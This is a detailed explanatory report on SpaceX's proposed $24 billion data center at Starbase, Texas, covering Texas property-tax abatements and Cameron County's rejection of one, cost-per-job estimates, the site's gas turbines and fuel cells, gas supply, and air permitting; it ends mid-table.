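Bekah Hinojosa, a Brownsville activist, called Starbase "Elon Musk's company town" after speaking at one of its commission meetings (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The best-known American company town was Pullman, Illinois, which George Pullman, a railroad-car manufacturer, built south of Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned the workers' houses, the shops and the church building. In 1894 it cut wages without lowering rents, and the strike that followed spread to railroads across much of the country. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the company had no right to own a town and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

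Starbase resembles Pullman in its dependence on one employer. The old Boca Chica Village is now a gated community that mainly houses SpaceX employees, according to The Texas Tribune. SpaceX does not own all the land, however. The 7,133 acres that Starbase annexed in September have 280 owners. Unlike George Pullman, the city also has to hold elections and open meetings.

SpaceX also has a stronger position than the Pullman company had, because its employees hold the offices that set Starbase's taxes and make its laws. The town of Pullman had no city government of its own. It was part of the township of Hyde Park and, after 1889, of Chicago, so officials outside the company held those powers. The term "company town" describes Starbase's economy well enough, but it leaves out these public powers.

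The most obvious advantage of the arrangement is speed. Only ten weeks passed between Brownsville's vote and Starbase's notice of a hearing on the tax break, which is very fast for a project of this size. Few people live in the city, and the tract has no homes. Having a single investor also makes it easier to know which company to blame if promises about the plant are broken. Some people outside the city are also in favor. Janie Melendez, a Brownsville teacher, told the Tribune that SpaceX had brought jobs the community needs. Louis Balderas of South Padre Island, who runs a business that follows activity at Starbase, thinks the water projects will solve the area's drought problems.

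Most of the site's neighbors live outside Starbase. The tract is next to the landfill of Brownsville, which has nearly 200,000 people, about 400 times as many as Starbase had when it incorporated. Brownsville's residents would live with any pollution or strain on the water supply. They can speak at Starbase's hearings but cannot vote in its elections. Some distrusted SpaceX long before the data center. Christopher Basaldú, an anthropologist and environmentalist in Brownsville, told Scientific American that the company had been "an extremely bad neighbor".

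Mosbrucker-Garza reports that the September annexation was not voluntary, although at least 12 of the 280 landowners signed in support of it. Owners who live elsewhere are now subject to Starbase's taxes and zoning, and they too have no vote on who sets them.

Brownsville residents help elect Cameron County's commissioners, who voted in November against discussing a county tax break with SpaceX. But Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so the county cannot exercise the control over land use that Brownsville gave up in August.

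## The property tax break

Cameron County, Starbase and the local school district can each tax the site, though the county cannot zone it. Texas has no state property tax. Each local body sets its own rate, in cents per $100 of value, and charges it on the same land, buildings and equipment. SpaceX asked the county and Starbase separately to give up their shares of the tax.

### How an abatement works

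Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code allows cities, counties and special districts, such as those that run hospitals, to exempt some or all of the value that a project adds to a property. The exemption can last up to ten years, and the owner has to promise specific improvements in return. The property's existing value remains taxable, and for land and buildings this is the value in the year when the two sides sign the agreement.

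Before granting an abatement, a local government must adopt general guidelines for abatements, which expire after two years. It also needs a reinvestment zone, an area it has marked out for development. Grimes County commissioners had to create one around a reservoir when SpaceX wanted an abatement for its planned chip factory northwest of Houston. The county's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) calls it "SpaceX Reinvestment Zone No. 1". The Starbase site needs no new zone because it is in the Cameron County Enterprise Zone, as Greenwood notes, and Texas law counts every enterprise zone as a reinvestment zone. The state created enterprise zones to draw investment to poorer areas.

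The government must then publish a notice at least 30 days before it votes. The notice has to identify the owner and the zone, describe the project and estimate its cost. It does not have to include how much tax the public would give up, or for how long. The notices from Starbase and Grimes County leave out both. The Grimes County notice describes a project costing $55 billion in its first phases and $119 billion if SpaceX builds every phase.

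The agreement must let the government recover the lost taxes if the owner fails to make the promised improvements. It does not have to allow recovery if the owner creates too few jobs, so the job forecast in an application is not binding unless the agreement repeats it.

### School taxes

Neither abatement would reduce SpaceX's school taxes, which are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill. The Texas Comptroller's *Appraisal District* (2025) lists Brownsville, Point Isabel and the county's other school districts as separate taxing units, and state law has barred school districts from signing chapter 312 agreements since 2001. A county can give up only its own tax, so a county abatement cannot by itself take money from public schools. Opponents argued otherwise in June, when Saronic, a maker of autonomous ships, sought an abatement from Cameron County, according to The Texas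 Tribune (2026).

A separate state program, the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), can reduce school taxes. It took effect in 2024 and replaced an older program that had expired. If the school district, the state comptroller and the governor all agree, JETI usually halves the property value subject to the district's operating tax for ten years. The Texas Comptroller has published a JETI application for SpaceX's chip factory that lists SpaceX, xAI and Tesla as partners.

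JETI's list of eligible projects includes factories and power plants that can run on demand, but it does not mention data centers. SpaceX would probably have a better claim for the gas plant at Starbase than for the computers. Even then, the comptroller would have to find that the company would not invest in Texas without the tax break. That would be hard to argue because SpaceX says construction at the site has already begun.

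Texas also refunds some sales tax to companies that invest in enterprise zones. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in January that SpaceX could receive up to $7.5 million for its Starship work at Starbase. Kristan Wong Karinen of Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that monitors business subsidies, asked why Musk should "get a pass" on taxes that others pay. The refund is small compared with the property tax on a large data center.

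### The county's vote

SpaceX applied to Cameron County on October 15 and revised its request on November 9. It asked for a 100% property tax abatement for ten years and offered to make negotiated yearly payments in lieu of the tax. According to *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request* (Marigny, 2026), SpaceX's application estimated a first-year taxable value of $13.8 billion, about 500 permanent jobs and 5,550 construction jobs. The taxable value is well below the $24 billion cost, probably because SpaceX would not have installed everything by the first assessment and because equipment loses value once it is in use.

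In *SpaceX’s old tax breaks in Cameron County expired last year*, Mosbrucker-Garza (2026) expected on November 11 that the commissioners would approve a public notice on November 17, then hold a hearing and final vote by December 29. Instead, after several hours in closed session, they voted 3-2 against publishing the notice, according to *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026).

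County Judge Eddie Treviño and Commissioner Joey Lopez cast the two votes in favor. Edwards reports that Lopez wanted to review the numbers before anyone decided, so his vote may not have been an endorsement of the tax break. By elimination, the other three members voted no, presumably including Sofia Benavides and Gus Ruiz. Cameron County's February agenda, *Regular Meeting* (2026), includes Benavides's name, and KRGV's *Cameron County approves 5% pay raise for elected officials and employees* (2026) identified Ruiz as a commissioner in August. Local reports give no reasons for the no votes, and the session was closed, so there was no public debate.

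The vote prevented the December 29 hearing, where the commissioners would have examined the financial terms. It did not stop construction, and Marigny reports that SpaceX has not announced plans to cancel or move the project. The company said on November 19 that it was still interested in talking to local governments, so it may apply again.

Because of the 30-day notice rule, a new hearing could not be held before January. The delay would cost SpaceX a little, because if the two sides signed in 2027, any buildings on the site on January 1 would count as existing value and stay taxable. But most of the expensive equipment would probably arrive after that date.

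### The request to Starbase

The county's decision does not bind Starbase. At 7 p.m. on December 9, the city commission will hear public comments on a tax abatement agreement under chapter 312 and an economic development agreement under chapter 380, the state's law on city grants and loans. Two of the three commission members work for SpaceX. Chapter 380 has no ten-year limit, so Starbase could abate SpaceX's taxes for a decade and then return later taxes as grants. It could also use the chapter 380 agreement to require roads or other improvements from the company. The notice does not make clear which of these uses the city is considering.

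Starbase's tax rate was 55 cents per $100 in the 2025–26 fiscal year. At that rate, a full abatement would cost the city $75.9 million in the project's first year. The city's budget that year was about $5.3 million, of which more than $4 million could come from property tax, according to KRGV's *$5.3 million budget proposed for city of Starbase* (2025).

*Starbase Set To Increase Property Taxes By 46%* reports that in August 2026 the city proposed raising the rate by about 25 cents, the most it could without asking voters. At the proposed rate of 80 cents, the abatement would cost about $110 million in the first year. If Starbase taxed the data center in full, a rate of less than 4 cents would cover the whole $5.3 million. The budget will grow with the city, but it is still odd to propose a 46% increase a few months before considering an exemption for what would be by far the largest taxpayer.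 SpaceX probably pays most of the city's property tax already, but the outside landowners whose property Starbase annexed in September would also pay the higher rate.

The public would lose less than the full $76 million a year from the city's abatement, because a city with so few residents has few uses for that much money and would probably spend a lot of it on roads and utilities that serve SpaceX. The county's tax, by contrast, pays for courts, jails and roads used by several hundred thousand people, including everyone in Brownsville.

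### What the tax breaks would cost

Cameron County's property tax rate for 2025–26 was 42.4393 cents per $100 (Cameron County, 2025). On $13.8 billion, that comes to $58.6 million in the first year, nearly a quarter of the county's $244 million budget. SpaceX's payments in lieu of taxes would have offset part of the loss, but press reports give no figure for them.

The tax bill would shrink as the computers aged. The table shows what each government would give up over ten years, depending on how fast the property loses value. The calculation holds tax rates at their 2025–26 levels and assumes that SpaceX neither replaces nor adds equipment. The last two columns divide the totals by 500 permanent jobs.

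| Value lost each year | Taxable value in year 10 | County tax over ten years | City tax over ten years | County tax per job | City tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13.8 billion | $586 million | $759 million | $1.17 million | $1.52 million |
| 10% | $5.3 billion | $381 million | $494 million | $760,000 | $990,000 |
| 20% | $1.9 billion | $261 million | $339 million | $520,000 | $680,000 |
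| 30% | $0.6 billion | $190 million | $246 million | $380,000 | $490,000 |

A 20% yearly loss in value seems a reasonable middle case, since the chips may lose 30% or more a year while the buildings and generators last for decades. At that rate, full abatements from both governments would cost $600 million over ten years, or $1.2 million per permanent job, before subtracting any payments in lieu of taxes.

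Counting construction jobs lowers the amount of tax given up per job. If 5,550 people worked for two years and 500 for ten, the project would provide about 16,000 years of employment, and the county would give up roughly $16,000 in property tax for each. But many construction workers may come from elsewhere, and they leave when the work is done. Saronic expects to create 10,000 jobs, 20 times as many as SpaceX's permanent jobs at the data center.

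Cost per job is a harsh measure of a data center, because the main benefit to a local government is usually tax revenue. An abatement removes most of that revenue, so jobs become the main justification for the deal.

The school district would collect its tax regardless of what the city and county decided, unless SpaceX obtained a JETI agreement. At 90 cents per $100 of taxable value, a fairly typical rate in Texas, the bill would be about $124 million in the first year. Much of that would not increase the district's budget, because Texas reduces state aid as a district's tax base grows.

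### The case for a fixed payment

In its November 19 statement, SpaceX argued that its payments would have given the county steadier revenue than ordinary taxes on equipment that depreciates, and warned that tax rates might fluctuate without the deal. If the property lost 20% of its value each year, the county's revenue from ordinary taxes on it would indeed fall, from $58.6 million in the first year to $7.9 million in the tenth. A county that hired deputies with the early money would later have to dismiss them or charge other taxpayers more. It could probably raise the rate without an election, because the state's formula allows a higher rate when existing property loses value.

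Still, SpaceX would have to make a steady payment of about $26 million a year to match the ordinary tax over ten years at a 20% yearly decline, or $19 million at 30%. Ordinary taxation also brings in most of the money early. The county could save some of it to even out its revenue without giving any up, or spend it on one-time projects such as drainage.

The ten-year term weakens the argument. When property loses a fifth of its value each year, about 89% of all the tax it will ever produce comes in the first ten years. Little of the original equipment's value would be left to tax when the abatement ended. SpaceX would probably replace many of the chips before then, since old ones waste scarce electricity. The county would collect more tax after those replacements under ordinary taxation, but not under a fixed payment.

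Grimes County's deal for the chip factory gives some idea of what SpaceX is willing to pay. In place of property tax, the company will pay $10 million at the start and then $20 million a year for 35 years, Quartz (2026) reports. KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026) gives the county's population as just over 34,000, so the annual payments come to almost $600 per resident.

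Twenty million dollars a year is very little for a $55 billion factory, though. At Cameron County's tax rate, it is the yearly tax on property worth $4.7 billion. Scaled to the cost of the Starbase project, the same terms would bring in about $8.7 million a year. Ordinary property tax would exceed that for the first nine years if value declined 20% a year, and for the first six if it declined 30%.

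One clear advantage of the Grimes payments is that they continue for decades. County Judge Joe Fauth called them "guaranteed" in ABC13 Houston's *Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility* (2026). If that guarantee holds even when the factory closes or its equipment becomes worthless, the county has a kind of insurance. Cameron County might value the same protection because SpaceX's two biggest tenants can leave in 2027. But the reported payment is a flat sum, so at 2% inflation the last installment would buy only about half as much as the first.

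A 35-year exemption is also much longer than chapter 312 allows. Tom's Hardware describes a package that includes obligations on jobs and infrastructure, a special zone for tax revenue, and the abatement with its payments. For the years beyond that limit, Grimes County is probably relying on other powers, such as grants that return the taxes SpaceX pays.

The Grimes commissioners approved the deal 4-1 on June 3, although residents had warned about strained local resources (Reuters, *SpaceX wins Texas county tax incentives for Terafab chip project*, 2026). David Tullos, who voted no, told ABC13 Houston that there had not been "an honest negotiation with SpaceX". Fauth expected the factory to attract suppliers, which is more plausible for a chip factory than for a data center.

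Cameron County's earlier abatement, which expired in 2025 after ten years, is a poor precedent for the new one. Governor Rick Perry's office expected $85 million of investment and 300 jobs when it announced the launch site, and SpaceX has since far exceeded both. Many of the launch pads and factory buildings will also remain useful for years, and the county can now tax them, whereas a data center's original chips would be nearly worthless after ten years.

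### Would SpaceX build anyway?

An abatement is worth its cost only if it changes what a company does. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them. In 2018, Nathan Jensen of the University of Texas at Austin estimated that 85% to 90% of the projects in the school tax program that JETI later replaced would have come to Texas anyway.

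At the top of Bartik's range, a tax break has a one-in-four chance of being decisive. If that chance applies here, the county's cost rises from $520,000 per job to about $2.1 million for each job the abatement can be expected to bring.

Some research is more favorable to competing for large projects. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (2010), by Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti, compared counties that won large factories with the runners-up. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. A data center that employs 500 people and buys most of its equipment from distant suppliers would probably do much less for nearby businesses.

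SpaceX seems very likely to build even without the tax break. Before the county voted, it had acquired the land, promised Brownsville up to $220 million to release it, and applied for an air permit. It is also in a hurry, and the county's tax is tiny compared with the cost of delay. A complete gigawatt of computing would cost roughly $40 billion, and the county's tax on it would be about $170 million in the first year. SpaceX would earn that much in about two days by renting out the same gigawatt at the prices in Anthropic's original contract.

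Taxes could matter more for the later phases, because SpaceX can install chips near Memphis, at Willcox or elsewhere, and the combined county, city and school taxes are much larger than the county's alone. The commissioners might reasonably offer something in return for a binding commitment to expand at Starbase. But the request they rejected was for the first phases, which SpaceX had already begun to build.

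## The power plant: turbines, fuel cells and gas supply

SpaceX has filed plans for two kinds of natural gas generators at the Starbase site. TCEQ has already permitted 35 turbines totaling about 750 MW. On November 13, SpaceX asked for permission to install about 4.3 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer, which would increase the plant's capacity to nearly seven times that of the turbines alone.

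### The turbines

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes incoming air, burners mix gas into it and light it, and the hot gases expand through blades on a shaft that turns a generator. The types SpaceX has chosen typically convert 34% to 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Most of the rest leaves as heat in the exhaust. Many utilities use that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which can raise efficiency to about 60%. But steam equipment takes years to build, and SpaceX has listed only gas turbines.

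SpaceX's consultants listed 35 gas turbines in a registration filed with TCEQ on September 8, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). Solar Turbines makes 18 of them, at 16.48 MW each, Mitsubishi makes nine, at 27.1 MW each, and GE Vernova makes eight, at 25.4 or 27.4 MW each. Their total capacity is 748 MW.

SpaceX describes all 35 turbines as temporary. It plans to remove them as it installs eight larger GE Vernova 7E turbines, each with an output of 88.56 MW. The permanent plant would have a total capacity of 708 MW, slightly less than the temporary one.

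SpaceX's mix of four turbine models from three manufacturers suggests that it took what it could get. With a free choice, it would probably have bought a single model to simplify spare parts and training. Turbines of these sizes come in mobile versions that crews can set up in weeks. Musk bought APR Energy this year, and Facilities Dive cites a turnaround of 30 to 60 days for its equipment. Facilities Dive describes APR as an operator of mobile turbines, while Business Report called the company Musk bought a turbine manufacturer. If Facilities Dive is right, the purchase gives Musk access to an existing fleet but does little about the shortage of new machines.

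That shortage could delay the permanent plant. Turbine makers have orders stretching into the early 2030s, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘* (2026), a Chinese report based mainly on TechCrunch's coverage. In the September registration, SpaceX entered "TBD" for the start of both construction and operation. Unless it has already reserved its eight 7Es or can find used ones, the temporary turbines could stay for years.

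New turbines of this kind cost very roughly $1,000 to $1,500 per kilowatt installed, or $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion for the eight 7Es. They can last 25 to 30 years, but turbines that run continuously need their hottest parts replaced every few years.

### The fuel cells

Bloom's machines are solid-oxide fuel cells, stacks of thin ceramic plates that operate at several hundred degrees Celsius. Air flows along one side of each plate and fuel along the other. Oxygen ions pass through the ceramic and react with the fuel, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide (Kilgore, 2026, *SpaceX's Ambitious AI Data Center Project at Starbase*). The reaction releases electrons, which flow through an external circuit to power the computers.

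A fuel cell wastes less energy than a turbine because it does not have to turn heat into motion first. Bloom's cells convert roughly 53% to 65% of the fuel's energy into electricity and are most efficient when new. They need about 40% less gas than SpaceX's turbines for the same output.

Each Bloom unit produces 325 kilowatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026). A 4.3 GW plant would therefore need about 13,200 units, consistent with the figure of more than 13,000 that 凤凰网科技 reports from the application. On 444 acres, that would be about 30 units per acre, with no land set aside for the data center.

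The ceramic stacks generally need replacing after about five years, though the cabinets and wiring last much longer. At that rate, workers at Starbase would have to replace the stacks in about seven units every day for as long as the plant ran. Fuel cells also cost more than turbines. At roughly $3,000 per kilowatt for large orders, 4.3 GW would cost about $13 billion, more than half of what SpaceX expects to spend on the first phases of the whole project.

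SpaceX and Bloom have not confirmed a supply contract. Investors seem to expect one, since Bloom's shares rose 18% on November 30, when Bloomberg reported the air permit application. But the permit would only let SpaceX install the equipment, and Voltgrid News points out that neither company has disclosed a price or delivery schedule. The order would be Bloom's largest by far. Oracle plans to buy up to 2.8 GW from Bloom but has contracted for only 1.2 GW, and the utility AEP has an agreement for up to 1 GW.

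Bloom would have trouble supplying 4.3 GW quickly. Bill Thayer, a senior vice president, said this year that the company expected to be making 4 to 5 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, twice its present rate (Сизов, 2026, *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією*). If production rises steadily to that level, Bloom will make 3 to 4 GW in 2027, so SpaceX could not get its full 4.3 GW that year even if it bought every unit. Bloom also has other customers, including NTT DATA, whose 900 MW start shipping in 2027. SpaceX is therefore very unlikely to have the complete installation before 2028. It could still start with a few hundred megawatts and add to it, which is easier with small units than with large turbines.

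### Will the fuel cells replace the turbines?

Voltgrid News found no statement on whether the fuel cells would replace the turbines or add to them. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) describes the fuel cells as the power supply for the $24 billion data center, which could suggest that they would replace the turbines. But EconoTimes notes that the application does not establish that fuel cells would supply all the site's electricity.

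The fuel cells are more likely an addition to the turbines than a replacement. According to 凤凰网科技, the fuel cells would power a data center for Starmind, the planned satellite network, while turbines would power a separate one with conventional chips. SpaceX argues that the two projects are economically independent. It has a reason to say so, because regulators might otherwise count their pollution together. Still, SpaceX had already named the 7E turbines as the replacements for its temporary ones, and nothing in the accounts of the November application suggests it has dropped them.

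The Starmind center would use chips that SpaceX is designing for its satellites. That would make it harder to rent to Anthropic or Google than a building full of Nvidia GPUs, because a tenant would first have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware. Starmind, the larger part of the campus, may therefore depend more on SpaceX's own plans in space than the turbine-powered part does.

TechCrunch also reported that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay, but it probably meant the eight 7Es, which 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) treats as a separate set. TechCrunch estimated that its eight turbines would emit 244 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than half of the 458 tons that another press estimate gives for all 35 temporary turbines at full output. Eight of the original turbines are unlikely to emit that much, because even the eight largest produce only 217 MW together, or 29% of the capacity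 of all 35.

### How big is the plant?

The permanent turbines and the fuel cells would together produce about 5 GW, half the 10 GW in Tom's Hardware's headline of November 11. At the time, SpaceX had not yet applied for the fuel cells, and the only generators it had listed for the site totaled 748 MW.

The headline's number therefore almost certainly came from SpaceX's company-wide target for 2027. SpaceX also has an unrelated 10 GW project elsewhere in Texas, a factory to make solar cells for data centers in space, described in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026).

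| Figure | What it measures | Basis | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 MW | 35 temporary turbines | SpaceX's registration of September 8 | Permitted on November 16 |
| 708 MW | Eight permanent turbines that would replace them | The same registration | No installation date |
| 4.3 GW | About 13,200 Bloom fuel cells | SpaceX's application of November 13 | Permit pending, no confirmed contract |
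| About 5 GW | Permanent turbines and fuel cells together | Sum of the two filings | Depends on both projects going ahead |
| 10 GW | All SpaceX data centers at the end of 2027 | Musk's statements to investors | Company-wide target, since raised |
| 10 GW | Output of a planned solar-cell factory near Austin | Permit filings in Bastrop County | Unrelated to Starbase |

The first data center can't count on even 748 MW, because the permit limits nitrogen oxides to 248 tons a year and the turbines would emit 458 tons at full output. If emissions are proportional to output, the 35 turbines could average only about 400 MW over a year. SpaceX could raise that average somewhat by running the cleanest units most.

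### Running without the grid

Customers on the ERCOT grid rarely notice when a power plant breaks down, because hundreds of others can make up the difference. At Starbase, SpaceX would have to provide its own reserve. The 35 temporary turbines are well suited to this because supplying 400 MW takes about 19 of average size, which leaves 16 to cover maintenance and breakdowns. Losing even the largest turbine would remove less than 4% of the plant's capacity.

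Losing one of the eight 7Es would matter more, since each supplies an eighth of the total. To allow for one turbine being down for maintenance while another is broken, SpaceX could commit only about 530 MW to the data center. Turbines produce less power in hot weather because warm air is thinner, so that figure would fall further unless the listed outputs already account for heat. By contrast, one failed fuel cell unit in 13,200 hardly matters, and technicians can repair it while the others run.

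Sudden changes in demand are harder to handle. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then wait while they exchange results, so the data center's power use can rise and fall sharply within a second. In a 400 MW facility, a 30% swing would be 120 MW, more than the output of four of the temporary turbines. A turbine's heavy spinning shaft absorbs some of the change, but its fuel supply takes longer to adjust. Fuel cells have no spinning parts to absorb the change, and rapid swings can strain their ceramic.

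Batteries can fill the gap because they respond in a fraction of a second, and they would not need to store much energy. Covering a 120 MW swing for a full minute takes 2 megawatt-hours, and replacing a failed 7E for the 15 minutes or so that a standby turbine might need to start takes about 22 megawatt-hours. SpaceX plans to combine gas power with batteries at Terafab, its chip factory in Grimes County. Neil Osnato, founder of Persistence Analytics Group, told Data Center Knowledge that gas provides the sustained supply there, while "batteries provide speed, stability, and continuity", Facilities Dive reports. SpaceX will almost certainly need batteries at Starbase too, but its air permit filings are a poor guide to how many because batteries produce no exhaust.

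An off-grid plant also needs a way to start after a complete shutdown. A turbine cannot run until outside power spins its compressor up to speed. Most power stations can take that power from the grid, but SpaceX would need batteries or diesel generators to start one turbine, which could then help start the rest. Solid-oxide fuel cells take hours to warm up to full output, so SpaceX would want to keep them hot and use something else as the emergency reserve.

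All this equipment depends on the same gas supply, so spare generators would be useless if a pipeline failed. In February 2021, a winter storm froze wells and processing equipment across Texas and cut gas deliveries when power plants needed them most. Osnato said that generating power on site "relocates the reliability boundary", and at Starbase that boundary would move to the pipeline. SpaceX could store diesel for turbines that can burn it, but the 956 Report describes the registration as covering natural gas only.

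Unlike a hospital or a chip factory, an AI data center can slow down. SpaceX could save a training run's progress, switch off some of the chips and resume later. The delay would cost money but would not ruin the work. Customers who use a finished model all day would be less tolerant of delays.

### Waiting for ERCOT

Connecting to the grid would spare SpaceX most of these problems, but Hiar and Webb reported that a company without a place in Batch Zero would wait years to connect. ACOEL, the website of the American College of Environmental Lawyers, notes that a completely isolated site also avoids connection costs and ERCOT's authority to curtail large customers' electricity. But SpaceX could not draw on ERCOT when its own plant had problems, or sell surplus electricity to anyone else.

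Independence costs a company little if it can rent out computers at 2026 rates. Two spare 7Es would cost roughly $180 million to $270 million. At the rates in Anthropic's original contract, the 530 MW that the other six could support would bring in about $18 billion a year, enough to pay for the spares in less than a week. Waiting until 2032 would cost SpaceX far more than the spares, even if rents fell to a fraction of their present level.

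Fuel is also a minor expense. At $4 per million Btu (British thermal units), the gas to run 1 GW of turbines all year would cost about $370 million, or around 1% of the rent on the same gigawatt. SpaceX therefore has little financial reason to wait for more efficient machines. The company would gain from fuel cells mainly because they pollute less per unit of electricity and may be easier to get.

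### How much gas would it burn?

At full output, SpaceX's 750 MW of turbines would burn around 180 million cubic feet of gas a day. They would generate 18,000 megawatt-hours in 24 hours and probably need about 10.5 million Btu for each one, or 189,000 million Btu in total. A thousand cubic feet of gas contains about 1.036 million Btu. The fuel cells need less per megawatt-hour, perhaps 6.5 million Btu averaged over their lives, but there would be far more of them.

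| Equipment | Average output | Fuel per megawatt-hour | Gas per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines, within the emission limit | About 400 MW | 10.5 million Btu | 100 million cubic feet |
| Turbines at full output | 750 MW | 10.5 million Btu | 180 million cubic feet |
| Fuel cells at full output | 4.3 GW | 6.5 million Btu | 650 million cubic feet |
| Turbines and fuel cells at full output | About 5 GW | Mixed | 830 million cubic feet |

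The fuel cells would use about 580 million cubic feet of gas when all were new and about 700 million when all were due for replacement. SpaceX would keep some units in reserve, so the last row is an upper estimate.

The site is well placed to buy gas. The Valley Crossing pipeline, which carries gas from Texas toward Mexico, passes through the Brownsville area and can move about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day. Enbridge's Rio Bravo project is meant to supply Rio Grande LNG, a terminal at Brownsville's port that will chill gas into liquid for export. The project consists of two parallel pipelines, each about 140 miles long, and a compressor station near the port, according to a fact sheet from the Sierra Club, which opposes it. Together the pipelines are designed to carry up to 4.5 billion cubic feet a day.

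At full output, the permitted turbines would use about 4% of Rio Bravo's capacity, and the whole 5 GW plant would use about 18%. The terminal's first three production units should turn roughly 2.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day into liquid, and the full Starbase plant would use more than a third as much.

The turbines are fairly easy to supply, but the fuel cells would add major new demand even in an area that exports gas. Pipeline capacity may also not be for sale, because exporters usually reserve it years ahead. Voltgrid News found no gas supply for the 4.3 GW in the sources it reviewed. SpaceX may have private arrangements, but it would need a contract with an existing pipeline or a new pipeline before it could run the fuel cells.

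### Starpipe

SpaceX is already working on its own gas pipeline in the area, called Starpipe. It would be eight miles long and is due to enter service by January 26, 2027, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026). A SpaceX affiliate, Lone Star Mineral Development, filed the plan in May with the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates pipelines. MacDonald (2026) reported in *SpaceX is reportedly planning to build its own natural gas pipeline* that the line would be 16 inches wide and run from the Port of Brownsville.

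Its announced purpose is to supply gas that SpaceX would turn into liquid methane fuel for Starship, which uses about 630,000 gallons per launch. Hundreds of tanker trucks deliver the methane now, which is too slow for the launch schedule Musk wants.

The methane for one launch amounts to about 52 million cubic feet of gas, which the 35 turbines would burn in seven hours at full output. Even 100 launches a year would average only about 14 million cubic feet a day. A short 16-inch pipeline can carry a few hundred million cubic feet a day at ordinary transmission pressures, so Starpipe looks much bigger than the rockets need. It could physically supply the turbines as well, though probably not all the fuel cells.

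The route makes that less likely. The power plant site is about 13 miles west of the launch pad. An eight-mile line that ends near the pad would begin several miles short of the site, so SpaceX would have to extend it or build a branch. The affiliate also filed its plan three months before Brownsville released the land for the data center. Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets*, from November 12, still described the Texas line as a connection to the launch site.

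The evidence so far suggests that Starpipe serves the rocket-fuel plant, not the power plant. The extra width may be room for growth, since a wider pipe adds relatively little to the cost of digging a trench. SpaceX could also want both facilities to draw on the same large pipeline near the port. Ted Kury, who directs energy studies at the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center, told Oil & Gas Watch that SpaceX probably wants its planned Florida pipeline for control over supply and price. A company whose data center has no other source of power would have even more reason to want that control.

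### Could it raise gas prices for others?

Starbase alone would probably have little effect on national gas prices. The full plant would use 830 million cubic feet a day, less than 1% of US production, and the permitted turbines would use less than a quarter of that amount. Prices around Brownsville could rise more if SpaceX and the exporters competed for limited pipeline space, though new pipelines would relieve that over time.

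The combined gas demand of many such plants is a more serious concern. Developers plan more than 80 GW of new gas power in Texas, about half of it exclusively for data centers, according to a Global Energy Monitor report cited by The Texas Tribune. If companies built all 40 GW of the data center plants and ran them continuously at 8 million Btu per megawatt-hour, the plants would burn about 7.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or around 7% of US production. Many of them may never open, but burning even half that much gas would add substantially to demand while gas exports are also growing.

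Data center owners would also be slow to cut back when gas became expensive. If fuel costs SpaceX only about 1% of what it earns from its computers, tripling the price would hardly affect how much it used. Households and factories would have to cut their use more, or producers would have to drill more wells. Gas plants generate much of the electricity on the ERCOT grid, so higher gas prices would also raise power bills. SpaceX's claim that Starbase will leave the public grid alone is fair with regard to wires and power stations, but the facility would still compete with the grid's gas plants for fuel.

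### Why not solar?

Musk spent years promoting solar power and batteries as replacements for fossil fuels, and Tesla sells both. When SpaceX left solar out of its plans for Terafab, Fred Lambert, editor of the clean-energy site Electrek, wrote that Musk's own companies had the cleaner option.

Facilities Dive cites a Tech Times explanation that solar panels produce direct current, and that the inverters that convert it to alternating current can distort the power supply, a problem for delicate chip-making machines. That may matter at Terafab, but it cannot explain the choice at Starbase. Fuel cells also produce direct current, so most of the planned power there would have to pass through inverters or similar electronics.

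Land is a better explanation. A solar farm in South Texas averages about a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so supplying an average of 750 MW would take about 3 GW of panels. At five to seven acres per megawatt, they would cover 15,000 to 21,000 acres, around two to three times the area of the city of Starbase. To run through the night, the data center would also need more than 11,000 megawatt-hours of battery storage, enough for fifteen hours at 750 MW. Cloudy weeks would require either several times as much storage or backup gas turbines.

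A smaller solar farm could still have reduced the gas burned during the day. Panels on 1,000 acres might supply 140 to 200 MW in full sun, and SpaceX could connect them to batteries it needs anyway. But the fuel savings would be worth little to a company earning tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, and SpaceX would have to find the land and build on it while trying to finish a data center as fast as possible. According to Business Report, The Wall Street Journal attributed the choice of gas to its ability to provide power around the clock much sooner than a grid connection could. Solar could also be built quickly, but 444 acres is too little land for it to power the data center around the clock.

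## The air permits

For an off-grid plant like the one at Starbase, the air permit is the main approval SpaceX needs from the state. The University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede from the power grid?* notes that such plants never appear in ERCOT's list of proposed power projects. TCEQ, which is used to regulating refineries and chemical plants, has therefore become "a principal state regulator of AI infrastructure siting."

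### How Texas permits a new plant

The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution, and Texas law extends the requirement to smaller ones. TCEQ issues the permits in both cases. A new gas plant usually needs one of these:

| Permit | Which plants | Pollution controls | Public involvement |
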